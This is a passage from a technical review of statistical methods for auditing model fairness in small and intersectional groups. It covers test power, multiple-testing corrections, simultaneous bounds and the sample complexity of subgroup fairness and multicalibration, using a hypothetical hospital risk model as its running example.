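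The auditor can apply the same test to miss rates by counting only positives. Suppose the hospital's model misses 40 of the 200 positives in the large group. The auditor would report a violation if the model misses at least four of the eight positives in the small group. This would detect a true miss rate of 40% only about 41% of the time, compared with 17% for the strict test above. It would wrongly flag a fair model 5.6% of the time, which is a better trade-off for most audits.

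Some groups are too small for any result to be significant. If 90% of people are refused overall, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the test to show that it is at a disadvantage. With a flat prior, after n refusals out of n, the probability that the group's true refusal rate is below 90% is 0.9 raised to the power n + 1, which first drops below 2.5% when n is 35. If 98% are refused overall, the minimum rises to 182. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the range below the minimum a "no-power zone". The hospital's small group is large enough for the test to show that the model serves it worse, but to show that the model serves it better, the group would need at least 16 positives, and the model would have to catch them all.

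A test can still have low power when the group meets the minimum size. If the group's true refusal rate were 98% and the overall rate 90%, all 35 members would be refused only about half the time, and a single acceptance would make the result non-significant.

Ferrara and colleagues support switching to the Wald test at 30 people per cell with results from the Adult census dataset. Across all groups and 20 random splits of the data, they found 1,159 violations with a threshold of one person per cell, 1,098 with 10 and 1,097 with 30, so the exact threshold matters little above about 10. The danger of switching too early is clearest in a group of two people, where the Wald and bootstrap intervals for the difference in selection rates both ran from −0.204 to −0.192, while the Dirichlet model gave −0.190 to 0.488.

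Another limit is that the test checks whether the gap is zero, not whether it exceeds a tolerance, so in a very large group it will report a violation for a trivial gap. An auditor with a tolerance should check whether the whole interval lies outside it. The test also treats each group separately, so false alarms accumulate as the auditor checks more groups. In some small groups in the COMPAS data, a fixed limit of 0.1 found violations in about half of the random splits, whereas the new test found none in any split. A test with little power would also be consistent, because it rarely finds a violation, though Ferrara and colleagues count this consistency as an advantage.

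They also describe the four-fifths rule as a limit of 0.2 on the difference in selection rates, although the rule applies to their ratio. The mistake doesn't affect the test, which doesn't use that limit.

The choice of test can matter as much as the amount of data. *FairTree* (2026) compares two tests of whether a model's errors are larger in one group, using simulations with 500 people. One test kept high power when the smaller group had 100 people. The other, a permutation test, had low power at every group size. It shuffles the group labels to see what chance alone produces. Every person in these simulations contributed an error measurement, so 100 people provided far more information than 100 hospital records with two positives.

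### What a synthetic benchmark shows

Roy and colleagues built KAISEN, an audit procedure for clinical models, and tested it on synthetic patients with disparities they had created, so the results show how audits behave, not how unfair real clinical models are. The benchmark has 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. They divided the test patients by 15 attributes, such as race and income, and by three pairs of attributes, which gave 78 subgroups. The median subgroup had 308 patients, and the smallest, Black uninsured patients, had 30.

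For each attribute, they calculated the smallest detectable gap from the number of positives in its smallest subgroup. The measured gap in error rates between age groups was 11 points, but the smallest detectable gap was 33. The age gap was not significant for any of the 16 diseases, but that is weak evidence that the model treats age groups alike. For income combined with race, the smallest subgroup averaged less than one positive, so the formula gave a smallest detectable gap of 298 points, although no gap can exceed 100.

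Comparing each gap with its smallest detectable size also predicted significance better than the size of the gap alone. The rank correlation with the number of diseases showing a significant result rose from 0.56 to 0.78. However, the gap between employment groups was significant for all 16 diseases even though it was below its smallest detectable size. This can happen because the calculation uses only the smallest subgroup, while the largest gap may be between larger subgroups.

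KAISEN's general table of power and sample size is not safe to use for planning. For 2,000 patients per group, it lists a smallest detectable gap of 3.2 points but only 26% power to detect a gap of 5 points. These cannot both be right, because a sample that detects a 3.2-point gap 80% of the time must detect a 5-point gap more often. The power column implies a smallest detectable gap of about 11 points. One column may count only positives and the other all patients, which would produce a disagreement in this direction. The table also disagrees with the text. For a 5-point gap and about 8,000 patients per group, the text gives 80% power and the table gives 73%.

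### Sample sizes in practice

Real evaluations are often too small for subgroup comparisons. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* looks at studies of AI that detects tuberculosis on X-rays and finds that 67% of the reported datasets risk being too small for an analysis by sex, even though men and women are usually the largest groups an auditor compares. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, a study of 45,602 women, 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 positives. With 300 positives in each of two groups and a miss rate of 20% in one of them, the smallest detectable gap in miss rates is about 10 percentage points.

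In *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025) suggest collecting enough data on a clinical model for a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 points. They wrote this for whole evaluations, but an auditor can apply it to each group. If sensitivity is 80%, each group must include 246 positives, or about 12,300 people at the hospital's base rate. With two groups of that size, the hospital could detect a gap of about 11 points, but it would need larger groups to detect a 5-point gap. Estimating calibration often takes more data than estimating sensitivity. In their example of a COVID-19 model, 413 patients were enough to estimate sensitivity at one threshold, but the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too moderate, required 949.

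In *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) examine how much data is needed to build a model. For a model of acute kidney injury, the usual minimum was 511 patients, of whom only about 13 would be Asian. When they added ethnicity to the model, the minimum rose to 795. At that size, the 95% interval around a patient's predicted risk averaged 35 percentage points wide for Asian patients and 13 for white patients.

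Leaving ethnicity out of the model made the average interval widths equal for both groups, at 17 points with 511 patients. Such a model could still be less accurate for one group, because the intervals measure sampling uncertainty and assume the model has the right form. If a group's risk differs, a model without ethnicity could produce narrow intervals around wrong estimates for that group.

The same arithmetic applies to a language model that might give harmful answers more often to one group of users than to another. Distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2% takes about 23,500 independent answers per group. Generating that many is easy, but answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. If each group's answers came from 100 prompts and the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.05, they would provide about as much information as 1,850 independent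 answers. Grading errors can matter even more. If a grader wrongly marked 1% of harmless answers as harmful, the measured rates would be about 1.1% and 1.2%, and the test would need about 180,000 independent answers per group.

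## What changes when many intersecting groups are checked at once?

An intersectional group consists of people who share values of several attributes, such as sex, age band and ethnicity. Auditing many of these groups takes far more data than comparing two large ones, mainly because each group is small. Making many comparisons adds less to the data needed, but it produces false alarms and exaggerates the gap between the best and worst groups.

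### Counting the groups

Suppose the hospital records sex (2 values), ethnicity (5), age band (4) and type of insurance (3). These give 2 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 120 full intersections, or cells, such as privately insured Asian women over 65. The auditor may also want to check broader groups, such as all women over 65. If any attribute can be left unspecified, there are 3 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 360 combinations. One is the whole population, which leaves 359 groups: 14 defined by one attribute, 71 by two, 154 by three, and the 120 cells. Every patient belongs to 15 of these groups.

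Each new attribute multiplies the number of groups. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups for a European audit with three two-valued attributes, three gender categories, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. If the hospital divided its records that finely, each group would average about eight people, and most groups would have no positives at all.

The next table adds the hospital's four attributes one at a time. It assumes that the cells are equally large, that the 400 positives fall into them at random, and that the model's true miss rate is 20% in every cell.

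| Attributes combined | Cells | Positives per cell | Standard error of a cell's miss rate | Standard errors needed to flag a cell | Typical gap between best and worst cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 2 | 200 | 2.8 points | 2.24 | 3 points |
| Sex, ethnicity | 10 | 40 | 6.3 points | 2.81 | 20 points |
| Sex, ethnicity, age | 40 | 10 | 12.6 points | 3.23 | 55 points |
| All four | 120 | 3.3 | 21.9 points | 3.53 | 100 points |

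The fifth column is the cut-off that keeps the chance of any false alarm at about 5%. It rises slowly, from 1.96 for a single comparison to 3.53 for 120. To detect a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25% with the higher cut-off, the hospital would need about 2,650 positives per group instead of 1,090, or 2.4 times as many. But dividing the data into 120 cells leaves each cell with 1/120 of the positives. An auditor who drops an attribute therefore gains power mostly from having larger groups and only slightly from having fewer tests.

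### False alarms and the largest chance gap

If the model is fair and each of 120 tests has exactly a 5% chance of a false alarm, the audit will produce six false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 99.8%. Testing all 359 groups would produce about 18. Overlap between the groups doesn't change this average, but it makes false alarms cluster. If the model happens to miss several women over 65 in the test data, the audit may flag women, people over 65 and some narrower groups together.

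With very small counts, a significance test produces fewer false alarms than its stated 5%. In a cell with three positives, the strict test from the previous section flags the model only if it misses all three, which happens 0.8% of the time when the true miss rate is 20%. Across the 120 cells, the hospital should expect about half a false alarm instead of six. But the test also rarely detects a real problem. If a cell's true miss rate is 40%, twice the normal rate, the test flags it only about 5% of the time.

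A fixed tolerance instead fails small cells whatever the model does. A cell with one, two or three positives cannot have a measured miss rate between 10% and 30%, the range that a 10-point difference constraint allows here. More than half of the hospital's 120 cells are that small. About four more have no positives, so their miss rate is undefined.

The largest gap grows with the number of groups even if the groups stay the same size, because more groups mean more chances of an extreme result. With 40 positives in every group, a fair model would typically show a gap of 7 points between two groups, 20 between the best and worst of ten, and 33 between the best and worst of 120. The hospital's cells also shrink as their number grows, so its gaps grow faster. Some of its 120 cells have a single positive, and in about 98% of samples a perfectly fair model will miss every positive in at least one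 cell and none in another, a gap of 100 points.

### Summaries that exaggerate unfairness

Auditors often summarize the rates of many groups in one number. In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) examined six of these summaries, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the variance between groups. When they split 5,000 simulated people into 5 to 150 equal groups, every summary overstated the true disparity, and the error grew with the number of groups. A model would therefore seem more unfair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands, even if its true performance varied equally in both.

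For the variance, the size of the error is known:

expected variance of measured rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

If the hospital's model is fair, the true miss rate is the same in every cell and the first term on the right is zero. The second term is 0.16/3.3, or 0.048, and its square root is 0.22. The measured miss rates would still vary across cells, with a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points.

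Since the second term can be estimated, it can be subtracted. Lum and colleagues use a correction that the statistician William Cochran introduced in 1954:

1. For each of the K groups, calculate the measured rate Y and its squared standard error, Y(1 − Y)/n.
2. Calculate the variance of the K rates, dividing by K − 1.
3. Subtract the average squared standard error. If the result is negative, report zero.

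A bootstrap interval for this estimate needs a second correction, because each redrawn rate Y* contains the noise of the redraw as well as that of the original sample. From the variance of each set of redrawn rates, Lum and colleagues subtract the average over groups of

2Y*(1 − Y*)/n − Y*(1 − Y*)/n²

which is almost twice the first correction. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

The intervals were tested on simulated data with 5,000 people in 100 groups. When every group had the same true rate, so that the true variance between groups was zero, neither the ordinary 95% intervals nor the single-corrected ones ever contained zero. The double-corrected intervals contained it more than 99% of the time. When the true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, the ordinary intervals contained the true variance in 10% to 15% of trials, the single-corrected ones in 60% to 68%, and the double-corrected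 ones in 93% to 95%.

The correction also reversed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained an income prediction model on the Adult census data and compared its sensitivity across five racial groups and eight age bands. Some groups were tiny; the oldest age band made up 0.1% of the test data. The ordinary intervals for the variance excluded zero for both race and age, which would normally count as strong evidence of a disparity. The double-corrected intervals included zero for both, which removes the evidence that the model is unfair but doesn't show that it is fair. The ordinary interval was never a meaningful test, because the variance of measured rates is zero only if all groups have exactly the same rate.

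The hospital's cells are smaller than the simulated groups, which had at least 10 people each. In a cell with three positives, Y(1 − Y)/n averages only two-thirds of the true squared standard error. After the first correction, a fair model would still seem to have a spread of about 13 points. Dividing by n − 1 instead of n fixes this, but is impossible for a cell with one positive.

An auditor can also compare a summary with the values that chance alone would produce. In *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023) shuffle the group labels among patients many times and recalculate the summary each time. Their "u-value" is the share of shuffles in which the real summary exceeds the shuffled one by more than a chosen tolerance. A low u-value counts as evidence that the model is fair enough. They tested a COVID-19 risk model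 on 3,519 patients in six groups defined by race and age. With a tolerance of 10 points, the u-values for the average gap and the largest gap were high, mainly because error rates differed between older and younger patients.

But with very small groups, an unfair model can pass the u-value test. In the hospital's 120 cells, the largest gap would be 100 points after nearly every shuffle. The real gap could not exceed that, so the u-value would be close to zero even if the model were badly unfair. Roy and colleagues also shuffle labels, 5,000 times and only among patients with the same outcome, but they require evidence of unfairness rather than fairness. They flag a disparity if the real gap is unusually large compared with the shuffled ones. In the hospital's cells, this test would flag no disparity, but that would not show that the model is fair.

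*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a summary measure that leans towards finding no disparity. For each group, it counts only the distance from zero to the nearer end of the gap's confidence interval. An interval from 8 to 52 points counts as 8, and one that includes zero counts as 0. This stops noise from inflating the average over groups. But a model tested on too few people gets a perfect score of zero, so two models' scores are comparable only if the auditor tests both on the same data.

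### Corrections for multiple tests

The usual remedy for false alarms is to demand a smaller p-value from each group. Suppose the hospital runs 120 tests. The five smallest p-values are 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.00042, 0.0015 and 0.0019, and the rest are above 0.05. Without a correction, the hospital would flag all five groups. Four standard corrections give different answers:

- **Bonferroni** compares every p-value with 0.05/120, or 0.000417. It flags two groups.
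- **Holm** compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/120, the next with 0.05/119, the next with 0.05/118, and so on, and stops at the first failure. It flags three.
- **Benjamini–Hochberg** finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × 0.05/120, and flags the first k groups. The fifth p-value is below 5 × 0.000417, or 0.0021, so it flags five.
- **Benjamini–Yekutieli** divides the Benjamini–Hochberg limits by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/120, or about 5.4. It flags none.

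| Correction | Groups flagged | What it guarantees | Does it hold for overlapping groups? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 2 | at most a 5% chance of any false flag | always |
| Holm | 3 | at most a 5% chance of any false flag | always |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | on average, at most 5% of flags are false | under some conditions |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | 0 | on average, at most 5% of flags are false | always |

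Bonferroni remains common. For example, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each subgroup with all other patients. Holm gives the same guarantee and never flags fewer groups, so auditors have little reason to choose Bonferroni over it. Benjamini–Hochberg suits audits whose flags lead to further investigation, where a few false flags do little harm.

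The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee can fail when tests depend on each other in certain ways, and testing groups that share people makes the tests dependent. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) proved that the guarantee holds in large samples for any pattern of overlap if each person's result is binary (missed or caught, for example) and the auditor compares each group with a rate known in advance. Under these conditions, overlapping groups tend to have high or low p-values together, and the guarantee holds under that kind of dependence. Cherian and Candès expect it to hold more widely, and in their experiments with an income model, the share of false flags stayed well below the limit even when the conditions failed.

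These corrections make it even harder to detect disparities in small groups. In the group with eight positives, a Bonferroni correction for 120 groups raises the number of misses the strict test requires from five to seven. If the true miss rate is 70%, the test's chance of detecting it falls from 80% to 26%. The corrected test can never flag a group with fewer than six positives, even if the model misses every one. Permutation tests also need about 2,400 shuffles to produce a p-value as low as the corrected threshold of 0.000417. Estimators that pool information across groups avoid some of these losses, but they require extra assumptions.

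Testing against a tolerance instead of zero reduces false alarms even without a correction for multiple testing. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) show that in large samples their test falsely flags a group 5% of the time if its gap is exactly at the tolerance, and almost never if the gap is smaller. If most groups are well within the tolerance, 120 tests will produce far fewer than six false alarms. They also offer a more sensitive version for early warnings, which misses fewer violations but raises more false alarms near the tolerance.

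A developer who has to show that every group is acceptable doesn't need to correct for multiple testing, because a false certificate requires an unacceptable group to pass its own test, which happens at most 5% of the time. But every group must pass. If each of 120 acceptable groups had a 99% chance of passing, and the tests were independent, all of them would pass only 30% of the time. Himmelreich and colleagues set multiple testing aside when they defined their optimist and pessimist. With many groups, the optimist would wrongly reject more fair models, and the pessimist would certify hardly any.

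### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A flag doesn't show how large a disparity is. Cherian and Candès also calculate a bound on every group's gap, such that all the bounds are correct together with a stated probability. The auditor can then look at the results, pick any group in the family and quote its bound without a further correction. The method works as follows:

1. Calculate the gap for every group in the test data.
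2. Redraw the whole dataset at random, with replacement, and recalculate all the gaps. Record how far each one moved.
3. Scale these movements by group size, so that the smallest groups don't dominate, and keep only the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that the largest movement stays below in 95% of the redraws.
5. Convert this value back into a margin of error for each group, and subtract the margin from the group's gap to get a lower bound. The upper bound works the same way.

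Each redraw changes all the groups at once, so the method accounts for their overlap. The estimates for two groups with nearly the same people move together, so including both barely raises the largest movement, whereas the Bonferroni correction counts them as two separate tests.

The scaling cannot make small groups informative. In the version that Cherian and Candès use, the margin is roughly proportional to the inverse square root of group size for groups with at least 1% of the data. Below 1%, halving a group's size quadruples its margin. The hospital's average cell is below that threshold, with 0.8% of the positives.

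The guarantee is also only approximate in small samples. In one of Cherian and Candès's simulations, all the bounds should have been correct at once in 90% of trials, but they were in only 81% to 84% with 100 or 200 observations, and in about 88% with 800 or 1,600. In *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested a bootstrap from Cherian and Candès's paper with 2,000 to 8,000 observations in two to ten groups. The bootstrap's 95% regions contained the true values 89% to 93% of the time, compared with 94% to 95% for Tang, Xie and colleagues' own method, which reweights the observations instead of resampling them. However, Tang, Xie and colleagues certify a model as fair whenever their test finds no significant disparity, whereas Cherian and Candès certify a group only if the data show that it meets the requirement.

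For flagging, they use Benjamini–Hochberg, since they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. They applied it to COMPAS scores for 6,781 defendants, testing intersections of race, sex and age for false alarm rates more than 5 points above average. Among Black defendants, the excess was concentrated in the younger groups, and the audit flagged nearly every group under 25, whatever its race. An audit by race alone would have missed this pattern. They also looked for groups in which a high-risk score was less often correct, and flagged women, women under 25 and white women under 25. These three findings are not independent, because each group contains the next.

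### Groups found by searching the data

Sometimes the auditor has no list of groups and uses an algorithm to search for people the model serves badly. The group it returns is the worst of many, so its measured error rate is likely to be higher than its true rate. Suppose a search picks the worst of ten groups with 40 positives each, all with a true miss rate of 20%. The selected group will have a measured miss rate of about 30%, but its expected rate in new data is still 20%. The statistical correction has to cover every group the search could have returned, not just the one reported or the few the auditor decides to test.

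The simplest solution is to search one part of the data and test on the rest. *SubROC* (2025) does this to find groups in which a classifier ranks people unusually well or badly. It compares each group it finds with 1,000 random sets of people from the held-out data, matched for size and share of positives, and applies the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) uses a decision tree to find groups in which a clinical model's predicted risks are wrong, and recommends estimating the errors again in independent data. Because estimates for the smallest groups are unstable, it also recommends checking whether the pattern holds without them.

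When positives are scarce, splitting the data leaves very few for testing small groups. If the hospital kept half of its 400 positives for testing, a group with 5% of them would have only 10. The alternative is to fix a family of groups in advance and use bounds that cover all of them. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes the same choice in research on treatment effects: splitting requires no assumptions but loses power, while a fixed family keeps all the data but can't find groups the analyst left out. For the hospital, a fixed family of broad groups is probably better, since its data could not confirm a disparity in a narrow one.

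Some methods use a test that already accounts for the search over subgroups. To check whether a model's errors change with age, *FairTree* sorts people by age and keeps a running total of how far each person's error is from the average. If the errors don't depend on age, the total rarely goes beyond a known limit, so a single test covers every possible age cut-off. With several attributes, the method applies a Bonferroni correction across them, splits the data where the evidence is strongest, and repeats the process in each part. For attributes with no natural order, such as occupation, it uses half the data to rank the categories by error and the other half to run the test.

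In simulations with five attributes and no real disparity, this test raised a false alarm in 2% to 5% of datasets. SliceLine, an older search tool with an adjustable threshold, found nothing in any of the simulations at its default threshold, including those with a real disparity. With a more sensitive threshold, it raised false alarms in 94% of datasets of 100 people, 76% of those with 200 and 3% of those with 1,000. The right threshold depended on the sample size and the size of the disparity, which the auditor doesn't know.

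A search that controls false alarms can still identify the wrong group. In another *FairTree* simulation, an essay-scoring model marked down essays on one topic, and boys and girls tended to choose different topics. The test detected a problem in every dataset but identified the topic as the source in only 66% of them.

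## How do subgroup fairness and multicalibration treat small groups, and how much data do they need?

Some computer scientists define fairness so that it protects a very large family of groups at once, instead of testing a list of groups one at a time. Subgroup fairness limits gaps in selection rates or error rates. Multicalibration requires predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies within every group in the family. Neither gives a small group much protection unless the dataset is very large.

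### Fair by sex and by race, unfair to their intersections

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, imagine a population in which half the people are men, half are Black, and sex and race are independent. A model selects every Black man, every white woman and nobody else. It selects 50% of each sex and 50% of each race, so separate audits by sex and race find no gap, even though the model selects no Black women. Such violations can arise without anyone intending them. Kearns and colleagues found similar ones when they applied standard training methods to real data.

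Protecting every conceivable subgroup is impossible, because the people whom a model misclassifies are themselves a subgroup, with an error rate of 100%. Kearns and colleagues therefore fix a family of groups in advance, such as all combinations of certain attributes, and require for every group in it that

group mass × |selection rate in the group − selection rate overall| ≤ γ

Group mass is the group's share of the whole population, and γ is the tolerance. With γ = 0.01, the selection rate of a group that makes up half the population may differ from the overall rate by at most 2 percentage points. The hospital's small group makes up 2% of the records, so its rate may differ by up to 50 points.

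The discount is much larger for miss rates, because the mass then counts only the group's positives. The small group's 8 positives are 0.04% of the hospital's 20,000 records. If the overall miss rate is 20% and the model misses every positive in the small group, the weighted gap is 0.0004 × 0.8, or 0.00032. A tolerance tight enough to catch this failure would also reject a gap of 3.2 points in the large group, which is close to the 2.8-point standard error of that group's miss rate.

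*An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) criticises the definition on these grounds, using the example of a model that selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. If q is the minority's share of the population, the weighted gap is 0.7 × q × (1 − q). It is 0.175 when the groups are equally large and 0.014 when the minority is 2% of the population. With a tolerance of 0.01, the same selection rates satisfy the definition once the minority falls below about 1.4% of the population. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) adds that small groups are often the disadvantaged ones.

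According to *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023), weighting by group mass stops the constraint from reacting to tiny groups, such as a group of one. It also reduces noise. If the hospital's model flags 10% of patients, the standard error of the selection rate is 1.5 percentage points in the small group and 0.3 in the large one. Multiplying by group mass turns these into 0.0003 and 0.0015, so the small group's weighted figure is less noisy than the large group's.

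This is why the definition can cover so many groups. With d two-valued attributes there are 2^d groups, and Kearns and colleagues note that on the order of d/ε² examples are enough to estimate an average for each group to within ε. Going from 10 attributes to 20 raises the number of groups from about a thousand to about a million but only doubles the data needed. Computation is the harder problem. They prove that finding the worst group is as hard as a learning problem that no fast algorithm always solves, although ordinary learning methods often find bad groups in practice.

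Differential fairness is an alternative definition that does not weight groups by size. It limits the logarithm of the ratio between the rates of any two groups. A small group therefore counts as much as a large one, but the constraint is as noisy as any other measure based on the ratio between the best and worst groups. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) notes that the inventors of differential fairness used a Dirichlet prior to stabilize the estimates for small groups, as Ferrara and colleagues do in their test.

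### What multicalibration requires

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worked independently of Kearns and colleagues and chose calibration over equal rates in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*. They illustrate the choice with rain forecasts for ten days in two cities. The forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain each day and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts match how often it rained in each city. But on dry days the forecast was 80% in A and 20% in B, so comparing errors on those days would make the forecaster look unfair to A.

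But calibration within a few broad groups is too weak. A lender could give everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan, equal to the community's average repayment rate. These predictions would be calibrated, but the lender would refuse everyone, including people who would certainly repay. Multicalibration rules this out if its family of groups includes one that identifies those people from the available data.

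The definition has three parameters: a family of groups, a minimum group mass γ that every group in the family must reach, and a tolerance α. For each group, it is possible to set aside at most a share α of the members so that, at every predicted value v,

|v − average true probability among the remaining members with prediction v| ≤ α

Unlike Kearns's definition, multicalibration doesn't multiply a group's error by its share of the population, so a group with 2% of the population gets the same tolerance as one with 50%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues chose this relative error partly to close a loophole. If each error were weighted by the share of the population it affected, a model could spread its predictions over many slightly different values, each assigned to so few people that no error would exceed the tolerance.

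Small groups lose protection in two other ways. First, the family excludes any group below the minimum mass. With γ = 0.02, the hospital's small group just qualifies, but a typical one of its 120 full intersections, with a mass of 0.008, does not. Second, when the outcome is rare, the permitted exceptions can include every positive in a group. With α = 0.1, the hospital could set aside 40 of the small group's 400 members, and those 40 could include all 8 positives.

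A tolerance of α = 0.1 is far too loose for a rare outcome. In a group with a 2% base rate, a model that predicted zero risk for everyone would be off by only 2 percentage points, so it would satisfy the definition without any exceptions. To be useful, α has to be well below the base rate, and the amount of data needed grows very quickly as α shrinks.

### The correction loop

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated model. It works on score cells, where a score cell is the set of people in one group whose predictions fall in one narrow band. If λ is the width of the bands, the algorithm goes as follows:

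1. Give everyone a prediction of 50%, or start from an existing model.
2. Go through the score cells of every group, skipping any cell that holds less than a share α × λ of its group.
3. In each remaining cell, compare the average prediction with the observed rate. If they are too far apart, add the difference to every prediction in the cell.
4. Repeat until no cell needs a correction.

Several passes are usually necessary because groups overlap. Raising the predictions for women over 65 also changes the average prediction for all women and for everyone over 65, and it moves people between bands. The loop must still end, because every correction reduces the squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least a minimum amount, and that distance was limited to begin with.

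This argument holds only if the observed rate in a cell is close to the true one, so the loop must skip cells with few people. Suppose three members of the small group have a predicted risk of 10%, and the prediction is right. In about 73% of samples, none of the three has the condition, and the loop would cut their predicted risk to zero. In the rest, at least one has it, and the loop would raise their predicted risk to 33% or more. Both corrections make a good prediction much worse. With α and λ both at 0.1, the rule skips cells with less than 1% of the group, which for the small group means fewer than four members.

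The skipping rule works only with a large enough dataset, because a cell of four people is hardly better than a cell of three. The thinnest cell that the loop may correct holds 1% of a group that makes up 2% of the population, or one person in 5,000. In the hospital's 20,000 records, that is about four people. Estimating a rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 people, so the hospital would need about 480,000 records.

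When a condition is rare, the skipped cells are also likely to contain the high-risk patients, whose predictions matter most, because most people have a low predicted risk and the high bands are nearly empty. If three members of the small group had a predicted risk of 70%, they would account for about two of its eight expected positives, but the loop would never check whether 70% is right for them.

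Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, also blame overfitting on cells with very few data points. They wanted to predict whether a language model's answer is correct, and formed groups by clustering similar questions and by having the model answer yes-or-no questions about each one. Their remedy is to use larger cells, which contain all members of a group whose scores are at or below a given value, or at or above it, instead of only those with exactly that score. Under a mild continuity condition, a model that is perfectly calibrated on the larger cells is also perfectly calibrated on the original ones. The hospital's few high-risk patients would be combined into one cell, although that cell would still be small.

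Besides thin cells, reusing the same data also causes overfitting. The cells depend on earlier corrections, so the algorithm repeatedly uses the same data to choose cells and to estimate their outcomes, which makes the estimates less reliable. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this with a method from privacy research. The algorithm submits its current estimate for a cell and gets a new, slightly randomized one only if the current estimate is far off. This limits how much any single patient's record can influence the result.

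They prove that, with these precautions, their algorithm needs at most log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 × γ^1.5) samples, up to a constant factor. For 100 groups, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.02, this is roughly 500 million. The bound is only an upper limit, but it indicates how the number of samples needed grows. Halving the minimum group mass γ nearly triples the bound, and halving the tolerance α multiplies it by 45. A weaker guarantee, which requires the average prediction to be right in each group but not at each predicted value, needs far fewer samples. The corresponding figure is about 23,000.

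Multicalibration is often recommended because it sacrifices little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that some multicalibrated model has a mean squared error at most 6α above that of the best model in any chosen comparison class. This guarantee is reassuring for common outcomes but weak for rare ones. If the hospital predicted a risk of 2% for everyone, its mean squared error would already be below 0.02, so the guarantee would be informative only with α below about 0.003.

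### The discount for small groups

Later research mostly measures multicalibration error as an average. For each group, it adds up the errors at all predicted values, weighted by the share of the whole population behind each one, and then takes the worst group. A group's contribution is therefore

group mass × average calibration error inside the group

This version needs no minimum mass and no exceptions, since small cells carry little weight. But it again discounts errors in small groups, as Kearns's definition does. If the multicalibration error is 0.01, predictions in a group with 2% of the population may be off by 0.5 on average. To guarantee an average error of at most 0.05 in that group, the multicalibration error must be at most 0.001.

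*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) establishes that, up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed for multicalibration grows as the error to the power −3, compared with −2 for ordinary calibration, which does not use groups. The next table omits constants and logarithms, so it shows rates of growth, not actual sample sizes.

| Multicalibration error | Average error allowed in a group with 2% of the population | Samples, ordinary calibration | Samples, multicalibration |
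|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no limit | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 1 million |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 1 million | 1 billion |

Tightening the error from 0.01 to 0.001, as the small group requires, multiplies the data needed by 1,000. Before this result, researchers knew that data proportional to the error raised to the power −3 was enough, but they could not rule out an algorithm that needed only a power of −2. The original algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues has been proven to achieve only a power of −7 on this measure.

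The power of −3 is a worst case, and it applies only if the family of groups may grow as the error shrinks. Even very slow growth, as a power of log(1/error), is enough. For a fixed family, the power stays at −2, because the groups divide the population into a fixed number of non-overlapping pieces, and a model can predict the observed rate in each piece. All 359 of the hospital's groups are built from the same 120 full intersections, so 120 predicted rates would calibrate them all. The constant would be large because each intersection has only about three positives. The model would also give every patient in an intersection the same risk, which is no use for deciding whom to follow up.

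The billion in the table also comes from imposing one weighted limit on every group at once. If the hospital cared about a single small group, it could calibrate that group's predictions separately, using only data from the group's members. By the same rough count, reaching an average error of 0.05 would then take about 400 members, or 8,000 if a growing family of subgroups inside the group also had to be calibrated. The hospital can't do this with many overlapping small groups, because correcting the predictions for one group changes the predictions for others.

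The algorithm that achieves the power of −3 returns a randomized model, which draws each prediction from a range of values. Two identical patients could therefore receive different risk estimates, which a hospital might find hard to defend. The best rates known for deterministic models are much worse.

### Where the power of −3 comes from

*Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), which studies forecasts made one at a time, explains why an exponent of −3 is enough. Suppose a forecaster knows the true probability of each event and rounds it to one of K values. Rounding adds an error of about 1/K. Chance adds an error of about √(K/N), because each value gets about N/K of the N forecasts. Increasing K reduces the rounding error but increases the error from chance. The two are equal when K is the cube root of N. The total error is then about N to the power −1/3, so the number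 of forecasts needed is about the target error to the power −3. With a million forecasts and 100 values, each of the two errors is about 0.01.

The harder half of the result is that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The proof in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* constructs a difficult problem in three steps:

1. Take about 1/ε types of patient, where ε is the target error, and let their risks rise like a staircase. Then shift the steps up or down by about ε in a hidden pattern.
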